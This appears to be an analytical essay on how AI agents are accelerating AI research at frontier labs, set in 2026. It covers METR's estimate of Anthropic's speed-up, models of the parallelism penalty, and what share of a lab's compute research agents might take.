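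METR's new assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

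METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

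METR's estimate depends on which models it includes. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, using the data available at the time. METR's is higher because it adds models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

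Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that benchmarks may also exaggerate the gain, because their tasks are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The doubling is METR's best judgement, and the benchmark data alone would also support a much smaller increase.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI would multiply that rate by about 1.7.

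That is a modest effect for 30,000 agents, and far smaller than the one Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

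The two figures could both be right, however. If AI made 44% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about 1.7 times as fast:

1 ÷ (0.56 + 0.44 ÷ 12) = 1.7

On this simple model, making the agents infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only to 1.8. Any large further gain would have to come from using AI for more of the work. That fits with Anthropic's statement to METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working autonomously. METR saw some signs that autonomous work will matter more soon.

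### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to achieve it.

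METR saw how much Anthropic had spent on running agents over time, according to the list quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That spending would be a far better guide to the agents' share of compute than a count of 30,000. METR also had data on inference efficiency, which would help convert the spending into tokens.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers could easily have imagined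 a much smaller number.

The exact figure mattered because Anthropic uses such thresholds to decide when the risks require more caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

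METR found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

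## How many copies the research would need

The number of copies a lab needs, as opposed to the number its chips can run, depends on what it wants them to do. Copies that only kept research going at its present pace would take up very little of a large lab's hardware. Speeding up the research staff's work tenfold might require hundreds of times as many copies.

### Replacing the researchers

Suppose a lab employs 3,000 researchers and engineers, a reasonable assumption for a large lab. Epoch AI puts the staff of all the leading labs at about 10,000 people, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the leading companies employ "thousands" of researchers.

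At Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 to 8 million tokens for each person's workday, replacing all 3,000 people would take between 0.7 billion and 24 billion tokens a day. The higher figure is 0.13% of the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. One copy writing 50 tokens per second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, so the lab would need between 170 and 5,600 copies.

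Labs already run agents on this scale. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents each spent a fifth of their time writing (the rough estimate from their decisions), they wrote about 26 billion tokens a day in August 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives newer figures for OpenAI, whose research organisation used 5.7 agent-workdays for every human workday in November, up from 3.1 in August.

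Pistillo and colleagues also describe the run in which OpenAI's agents produced a machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. That is 35 billion tokens a day, more than the highest estimate for replacing 3,000 researchers. If all the agents ran the whole time, each averaged 41 tokens per second. At that speed, running 5.7 agent-workdays for each of 3,000 researchers would generate 20 billion tokens per working day.

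Neither company has replaced its researchers, because the agents still can't do all of the work. Claude sessions are also idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person, according to an Anthropic figure that Pistillo and colleagues quote. Agents that needed no help could do up to five times as much work without the lab running more copies.

### The parallelism penalty

Forecasters expect far larger numbers because they assume that a lab will use its agents to speed research up. Ten times as many researchers don't make ten times as much progress. Some of them try the same idea without knowing it, they spend more time coordinating, and some steps can't begin until others have finished. Economists represent this loss with an exponent, λ:

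speed-up = (workers ÷ original workers)^λ

With λ = 1 there is no loss, and with λ = 0 extra workers contribute nothing. The table shows how many workers a lab of 3,000 would need for its labour to get ten times as much done per day. Each worker does as much in a workday as a person, using 2.7 million tokens.

| λ | Increase in the workforce | Workers | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 30,000 | 0.08 trillion |
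| 0.7 | 27-fold | 80,000 | 0.2 trillion |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 300,000 | 0.8 trillion |
| 0.4 | 316-fold | 950,000 | 2.6 trillion |
| 0.3 | 2,150-fold | 6.5 million | 17 trillion |

A small change in λ affects the number of copies needed more than almost any detail of the hardware. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.4 multiplies that number by 12. At a λ of 0.3, the lab would need nearly all the tokens that OpenAI's inference chips could produce in 2025.

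The formula is part of a wider model of research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, writes the model as:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software or the stock of ideas, I is research input, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. If a lab multiplies its researchers by n overnight, A has not yet changed, so progress is n^λ times as fast. As A grows over the following months, β determines how much of that speed-up remains.

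### How large is the penalty?

Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate both exponents for three subfields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues average the results to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so a lab could get its tenfold speed-up with only about five times as many people.

There are good reasons not to use this number as a parallelism penalty. Compute grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by counting the people who had published in each subfield. If researchers in neighbouring fields contributed too, and their number grew faster than the number counted, the count understates the growth in labour and makes each researcher look more productive.

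The data also constrain the ratio of λ to β more tightly than λ itself. When research input and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of input must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency in the model. A λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5 would therefore fit such data about as well as a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01.

Once AI does all the research, better software provides more or better researchers, and progress accelerates if the ratio λ ÷ β is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9, though for two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the evidence inconclusive. Chan and colleagues calculate that if λ stayed at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. If both exponents were half as large, the ratio would be the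 same, but the tenfold rise would take about 32 months.

Forecasters have mostly chosen lower values of λ by judgement. Davidson used 0.7 in his model of AI takeoff. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model reduces a 32-fold increase in coding labour to less than sixfold, which implies about 0.5. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees but only 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000, because they expect each further increase to help less.

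A falling exponent is probably more realistic than a constant one. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, whereas a lab with capable agents could add that many workers as soon as it had the chips. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have tested these models only against growth of a few per cent a year. The models also imply that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress, which can't be right because some problems have to be solved in order. Epoch AI uses separate parameters for this limit on parallel work and for how quickly ideas get harder to find.

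AI workers may also face a different penalty than people do. Copies of one model might keep having the same ideas, and Greenblatt and Lifland have to assume that a lab has solved this problem. But they also expect copies to coordinate better than people and share knowledge more easily. Evidence from human research teams can't show which effect is larger.

### Why faster copies beat more copies

Speed avoids the penalty. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, adding workers can never make it more than ten times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. A worker who does everything ten times as fast also finishes those steps in a tenth of the time. For a lab whose copies differ from its human staff in both number and speed, the formula becomes:

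speed-up = speed of each copy × (copies ÷ original workers)^λ

The table shows different ways for the lab of 3,000 to reach a tenfold speed-up of its labour.

| Speed of each copy | Copies, λ = 0.4 | Human-equivalents, λ = 0.4 | Copies, λ = 0.7 | Human-equivalents, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 950,000 | 950,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 2 times | 168,000 | 335,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
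| 5 times | 17,000 | 85,000 | 8,100 | 40,000 |
| 10 times | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

With λ = 0.4, 3,000 fast copies achieve as much as 950,000 slow ones while doing about a thirtieth of the total work. A count of human-equivalents can therefore be misleading, because a million made up of slow copies may advance research no more than 30,000 made up of fast ones.

Faster copies need more hardware, however, because small batches use chips less efficiently. Under Steinhardt's rule, a copy that runs ten times as fast uses as much hardware as about 32 ordinary copies, so the 3,000 fast copies would use as much as 95,000 ordinary ones. That is a tenth of what the lab would need to do the same work with ordinary copies if λ were 0.4, but slightly more than it would need if λ were 0.7. Steinhardt's rule implies that speeding up copies takes less hardware than adding more when λ is below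 0.67. The steeper tradeoff in Dean's figures lowers that threshold to 0.56. Dean expected labs to shift slightly towards speed in 2028, as extra copies became less useful.

An agent's speed compared with a person's also depends on how many tokens a workday's work takes. If it takes 2.7 million, a copy has to write 310 tokens per second to do ten workdays' work every 24 hours. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run wrote 41 tokens per second, so they would do 1.3 workdays' work in that time. If a workday's work took 240,000 tokens, they would do 15.

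Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue that extra speed would help a great deal. They compare three imaginary companies that have the same total amount of compute but different staff:

| | Employees | Working time | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | Nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | Like a future leading lab |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

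AutomatedCorp represents a lab with 200,000 copies working 50 times as fast as people, or 10 million human-equivalents. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match all of SlowCorp's achievements. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

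One objection is that today's labs may already have a good balance of staff and chips. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the water would lose most of the wheat crop, but a hundred times as much water would add little without more land. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without any sign that the field works well only within a narrow range. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but the argument still depends on a guess about SlowCorp. Someone who thought SlowCorp would do a third as well as NormalCorp could use the same reasoning to predict only a threefold gain.

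### From faster labour to faster progress

Experiments also take compute, so making a lab's staff ten times as productive wouldn't make its models improve ten times as fast. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which each employee is replaced by 30 copies that think 30 times as fast as a person. The researchers thought compute for experiments would likely be a bottleneck, though they also thought so much labour could get more out of each experiment. With the parallelism penalty, the scenario's 900-fold increase in labour is equivalent to a 117-fold speed-up if λ is 0.4 and a 324-fold speed-up if it is 0.7.

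Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough way to convert faster labour into overall progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it after Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model. It measures the gain by asking how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. It then estimates:

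speed of algorithmic progress = labour speed^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If employees worked four times as fast with the same compute, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall rate of progress would require employees to work 5.3 times as fast, or about eight times as fast according to the AI Futures Project's model.

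Redwood Research considers exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling progress would require labour to go 21 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3, and 3.7 times as fast with 0.7. Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take about ten times the gain it had observed, or around 40-fold, but Redwood Research thinks a 40-fold speed-up would much more than double progress. It guessed that Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's labour only about 1.55 times as fast. METR later estimated that AI multiplied Anthropic's rate of progress by about 1.7, which would correspond to labour going 3.7 times as fast by Redwood Research's formula.

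The next table combines this formula with the parallelism penalty for the lab of 3,000. The copies work at human speed, and the compute for experiments stays the same.

| Aim | Labour speed-up required | Copies, λ = 0.7 | Copies, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present pace | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Double overall progress | 5.3 | 32,000 | 190,000 |
| Make labour ten times as fast | 10 | 80,000 | 950,000 |
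| Make overall progress ten times as fast | 129 | 3.1 million | 570 million |

A tenfold increase in labour speed increases overall progress only 2.7-fold, and raising that to tenfold requires at least 39 times as many copies. The last row applies the formula to too large an increase to serve as a forecast. Redwood Research expects the formula to hold for increases of less than about 30-fold, and with larger increases the shortage of experiment compute might become more severe. Still, the row shows how a forecaster could think that a lab with only a few thousand employees has a use for hundreds of millions of AI workers.

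It also shows why a lab seeking a large acceleration would want fast copies. In Greenblatt and Lifland's example, 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed make labour about 160 times as fast if λ is 0.3. Redwood Research's formula converts this to algorithmic progress about 16 times as fast, close to Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess of 20. The agreement isn't independent evidence, because Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

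### The estimates in tokens per day

These estimates can be compared in tokens written per day, because forecasters disagree much less about what a token is than about what a worker is. The right-hand column shows how many human workdays of work the copies could complete in a day, calculated by dividing each total by 2.7 million tokens.

| Estimate | Tokens per day | Workdays per day |
|---|---|---|
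| Replacing 3,000 researchers | 0.0007 to 0.024 trillion | 3,000 by definition |
| Anthropic's 30,000 agents, each writing a fifth of the time | 0.026 trillion | 9,600 |
| The same agents writing nonstop at 50 to 100 tokens per second | 0.13 to 0.26 trillion | 48,000 to 96,000 |
| 6% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 4.1 trillion | 1.5 million |
| Dean, early 2027 | 6 trillion | 2.2 million |
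| Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's inference compute | 10 trillion | 3.7 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2027 | 12 trillion | 4.4 million |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's inference compute in 2025 | 19 trillion | 7 million |
| Dean, late 2027 | 22 trillion | 8.3 million |

The figure for 6% of OpenAI's compute is 1.74 million H100e multiplied by 6%, the share Dean expected research agents to get, and then by Epoch AI's ratio of about 15 digital workers per H100e of inference compute.

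The capacity estimates, in the last six rows, differ by only about a factor of five. Most of the 300-fold gap between Dean's 300,000 copies and Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalents therefore comes from differences in definitions.

Chan and colleagues' central estimate is 20 million researchers, nearly three times Epoch AI's 7 million, although they assume about half as many tokens in total. Their estimate is higher because they allow only 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day, a figure based on the RE-Bench runs. They accept that this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. The range is partly a matter of definition, but it also reflects real uncertainty about how much text research takes. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models, which may not be true of the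 first such systems.

Similar totals can also come from different assumptions about the model and the chips. Dean's figure for early 2027 is 1.5 times the one for 6% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but he assumed a model with at least 33 times as many active parameters as Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5. He gave the agents only about four times as many H100e, so each would have to do at least 12 times as much arithmetic as in Epoch AI's estimate. If chips fall short of that, a lab would have to use a smaller model than Dean's or generate fewer tokens.

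The wide gap between these capacities and Anthropic's agents is mostly the difference between what a company could run and what it does run. The gap becomes a real test of Dean's forecast in early 2027. More copies would close only part of it, because Dean's copies write 230 tokens per second and the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run averaged 41.

The forecasters would still disagree about λ even if they agreed on every number in the table. If λ is 0.4, the 1.5 million human-equivalents from 6% of OpenAI's 2025 compute would be more than enough to speed up the labour of 3,000 researchers tenfold, provided the agents could do all of the work. If λ is 0.3, OpenAI would have needed more than four times as many human-equivalents, or faster copies.

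## What share of a lab's compute the research agents would take

Dean forecasts that research agents will take 6% of a company's compute in 2027. The number of copies depends on that share as much as on the number of chips, but outsiders have little to check it against. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the figures economists need to model automated AI research, and reports that no data are available on how much labs spend running models for their own research. We therefore have to estimate the share from what agents cost and how much they depend on experiments.

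### Compute by lab and by use

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading labs used at the end of 2025 for research, training and customers combined. The last column shows what a 6% share would come to.

| Lab | Compute (H100e) | 90% interval | 6% of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 105,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 95,000 |
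| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 71,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 60,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 37,000 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier models and other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show. The OpenAI figure leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these would add about 25%, which would make the share taken by any given number of agents one fifth smaller.

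OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and gave research more than half in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments, and only about a tenth went to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

Research agents draw on the research half of a lab's compute, and OpenAI has published only how fast their share of it grew. When it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI said the share of research compute going to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start of the year.

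### Why Dean stopped at 6%

Dean expected the agents' share of compute to rise much less than the experiments' share. The last row of the table gives the agents' compute as a fraction of the compute for agents and experiments combined.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running research agents | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
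| Training runs and synthetic data | 60% | 60% | 60% | 57% | 50% | 44% | 42% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Agents ÷ (agents + experiments) | 20% | 38% | 40% | 30% | 22% | 18% | 15% |

He stops at 6% because a larger share would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments. Agents would finish designing tests and then wait for chips to run them. In his forecast, compute for running agents grows about sixfold from the 2026 average to the end of 2027, while compute for experiments grows 22-fold.

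The starting point of 1% in 2024 is probably much too high. Dean guessed that OpenAI used about 1,000 H100s for this purpose, or 0.4% of the 250,000 he thought it had. He calculated that 1,000 H100s could produce 250 billion tokens a year from a model with 2 trillion parameters, or about 800,000 tokens a day for each of 1,000 employees. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the chips could produce 5 trillion tokens a year, 20 times as many. The usage he described would have needed about 50 H100s, or 0.02% of the company's compute. This error doesn't affect his reason for keeping the share low in 2027, but it means he had no real measurement to extrapolate from.

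### A rule for dividing the budget

We can turn Dean's reason into a formula. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of compute for agents and experiments together, and that progress depends on both:

progress = (agents' compute)^α × (experiment compute)^(1−α)

The exponent α is the percentage by which progress rises when the agents' compute rises by 1%. One more H100e adds α × progress ÷ agents' compute if it runs agents, or (1−α) × progress ÷ experiment compute if it runs experiments. If one gain were larger, the company could speed up its research by moving a chip to that use. The two gains are therefore equal at the best split, which happens when the agents get the fraction α of the combined compute.

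Dean forecasts that in late 2027 agents will take 6% of a lab's compute and experiments will take 35%. If that is the best split, α is 6 ÷ (6 + 35), or about 0.15. He chose the shares by judgement, so 0.15 reflects his forecast and isn't an independent measurement of α.

Cunningham and colleagues give the same rule for any number of inputs, including salaries and compute. If a company divides its spending optimally, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. Even if the division isn't optimal, it shows what the company believes each input is worth.

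The value of α depends on what counts as an experiment. Under Epoch AI's broader definition, if final training runs took a tenth of research compute in late 2027, the agents' 6% would be only 8% of what remained.

A company that missed the best split would lose little progress. With α at 0.15, it could give agents 5% to 30% of the combined budget and lose at most 7%. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, that range is 2% to 12% of all the company's compute. Two equally well-run labs could therefore differ sixfold in how many copies they run.

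Redwood Research's formula gives labour much more weight, with an exponent of 0.55 and a plausible range from 0.3 to 0.7. Multiplying that exponent by the parallelism penalty λ gives the exponent on the agents' compute. The table shows the best fraction of the combined budget to give the agents if they do all the labour.

| Labour exponent | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 23% | 15% |
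| 0.55 | 55% | 46% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 62% | 48% |

Only the lowest labour exponent with the heaviest penalty gives Dean's 15%. At Redwood Research's central value and a λ of 0.4 to 0.7, agents would get 33% to 46% of the combined budget. For Dean's late-2027 company, that would be 13% to 19% of all its compute, two to three times his figure. The agents' best share is lower while people still do part of the work.

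### Can better agents make up for scarce experiments?

Under this formula, the best split stays the same however good the agents become. The formula holds only when the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, equals 1. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and additional agents soon lack the compute to test their ideas. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and careful thought can replace many trial runs.

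If agents come to do q times as much work per H100e while experiments stay equally useful, the best split changes as follows:

new ratio of agents' compute to experiment compute = old ratio × q^(σ−1)

The table starts with agents at 40% of the combined budget, as in Dean's figures for 2026, and assumes that this was the best split at the time. Total compute stays fixed.

| σ | Agents' part, 10 times as productive | Research output | Agents' part, 100 times as productive | Research output |
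|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.9x | 6% | 2.4x |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5x | 40% | 6.3x |
| 2 | 87% | 4.6x | 99% | 41x |

If σ is 0.5, a company should move chips away from its agents as they improve, because fewer agents can then supply all the ideas it can test. Even infinitely productive agents would raise research output only 2.8-fold. If σ is 2, the company should instead move nearly all its chips to the agents.

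In Dean's forecast, the agents' share of the combined budget falls from 40% to 15% as they improve, which fits the case of complements. This fall implies a σ of about 0.4 if the agents' work per H100e rises 10-fold over that period, and about 0.7 if it rises 100-fold.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to try to estimate how easily one can replace the other in AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites them as arguing that labour and compute are complements in frontier experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

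Much depends on how large an experiment has to be. If results from small models carry over to large ones, a company can run more small tests as its compute grows. If a useful test has to use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a company that increases all its compute tenfold can still run only the same number of tests. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

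Some evidence favours large experiments. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. As Chan and colleagues report, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Testing only at the smaller scale would have underestimated its advantage fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues offer another possible explanation for such results, which is that companies found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger training runs. With a fixed amount of compute, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that also work at small scale.

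Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating AI research alone probably wouldn't accelerate AI progress. Tom Davidson is more open to the possibility, and in a 2025 report he and Daniel Eth explored how software progress alone might keep accelerating. In a 2026 paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues add that more capable AI can bring in money for more chips, which would relieve a shortage of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect this route to be slower because it depends on economic growth and on building more hardware.

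Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment also points towards large gains from labour, since they expect AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress at least ten times as fast as a normal lab with the same compute. With σ at 0.5, better agents could never give the table's hypothetical company a tenfold gain. If Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate is right, either σ is higher or experiments matter much less than they do in the table.

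A lab could test directly how its research progress depends on labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, and using AI labour to make the test cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

In OpenAI's survey, researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep their agents. If those losses are equally bad, the exponent on compute should be about 1.4 times the exponent on headcount, which gives 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for headcount. A company whose agents could replace its staff one for one would then give agents 41% of the combined budget. That is much closer to Redwood Research's view than to Dean's. However, people who use agents all day may not know how they would manage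 with fewer colleagues.

### Whether AI progress could sustain itself

The agents' share also affects whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, progress would keep accelerating if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15%.

One way they model this gain is to multiply the agents' share of total research spending, including salaries, by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. They put this factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, agents would have to account for about half of all research spending for the acceleration to sustain itself.

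Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the gain from reports by Anthropic's staff, who said they became four times as productive while Claude improved by about 16 points. That works out at 9% per point, which is below the threshold. But with the same factor, a gain of 9% per point would require agents to take 30% to 60% of research spending, far more than they appear to take now. The reported productivity gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Their factor may also be too low, because it combines two studies of older models on different tasks.

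### What OpenAI's spending implies

OpenAI has published what its researchers' inference would cost at customer prices, and Epoch AI reports that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI doesn't say how many researchers it has, so the table assumes 3,000, all using agents every day of the year. The last column halves the cost because Epoch AI guesses that half of what OpenAI charges is gross profit.

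| Daily use per researcher | Yearly cost | Share at customer prices | Share at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 (August median) | $0.7 billion | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| $940 (lowest possible August average) | $1.0 billion | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| $3,260 (lowest possible October average) | $3.6 billion | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| $7,000 (August 90th percentile) | $7.7 billion | 15% | 7.7% |

The August average was above the median, as the second row shows. The 15% estimate is too high unless the top tenth used enormous amounts, because everyone else used less than $7,000 a day. Under the generous assumptions that the lower half used $600 each, the next 40% used $7,000 and the top tenth averaged $14,000, the overall average would be $4,500 a day. That is 10% of the budget at customer prices and 5% at half price. If OpenAI had 3,000 researchers, its agents therefore probably took between 1% and 5% of its compute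 in August.

With 1,000 researchers, all these shares would be a third as large. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, which makes a large number of researchers more plausible. If the daily figures apply only to working days, the shares fall by about 30%. But the figures leave out some agent use, and they don't cover staff outside the research organisation.

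At half price, even the lowest possible October average gives about 3.6%, close to the 4% Dean forecast for 2026. But Dean's forecast is an average for the whole year, and OpenAI's agents used very little compute in the first half. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart in which the median researcher's use is near zero in February and reaches only about $150 a day in June. He guesses that the steep rise after late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The 2026 average is therefore probably below Dean's forecast, though the share at the end of the year may be above it.

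The share could stay small even after a 100-fold increase because the early figures were so low. At $150 a day each, 3,000 researchers would use 0.3% of OpenAI's yearly compute budget, or about 0.7% of the research half. If use had grown 100-fold to reach that level, it would have started at less than 0.01%. Cunningham and colleagues also assumed that inference was still a small part of research spending compared with salaries and experiments.

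All these estimates cover the tokens the agents use but not the experiments they launch. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for research and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Dean gives agents a small share for this reason.

### What would raise or lower the share

Agents use more compute when they reason for longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a "max" setting that gives it extra time to explore alternatives and check its work. But it can also write small programs to filter the output of its tools, so it has less text to read. Whether a task takes more or fewer tokens overall depends on how often researchers choose the slower settings, which they have good reason to do when a mistake could waste a large experiment.

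Monitoring adds to the compute that every agent takes. Dean assumes that a model needing a tenth as much compute checks half of the agents' text, which adds 5% to the agents' compute. For agents that take 6% of a company's compute, that is only 0.3% of the total. If a model as large as the agents read everything they wrote, monitoring could take nearly as much compute as the agents, although reading takes less compute than writing. Dean forecasts that all monitoring will take 3% to 4% of compute in 2027, more than twice what his rule gives.

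A company that withholds its best model from customers also has more compute for research. In Dean's forecast, the share of compute that serves customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, partly because the company delays releases so that it can use the models itself. If all 20 percentage points went to agents and experiments, agents would get 3 of them if α is 0.15 and 8 if α is 0.41.

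OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that when a company restricts one of its models, it soon puts the chips to other use. After OpenAI limited where researchers could run Astra, the compute for reinforcement learning experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the decline. Restricting only agents might similarly leave more chips for experiments without reducing total research compute.

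Running models more efficiently need not reduce the agents' share of compute. OpenAI says it gets more output from the same hardware through caching, speculative decoding and better load balancing, and that GPT-5.6 Sol made several of these improvements on its own. If σ is 1, a company that can run twice as many agents per chip should give agents the same share and run twice as many. The share falls only if agents and experiments are complements (σ below 1), and it rises if they are substitutes (σ above 1).

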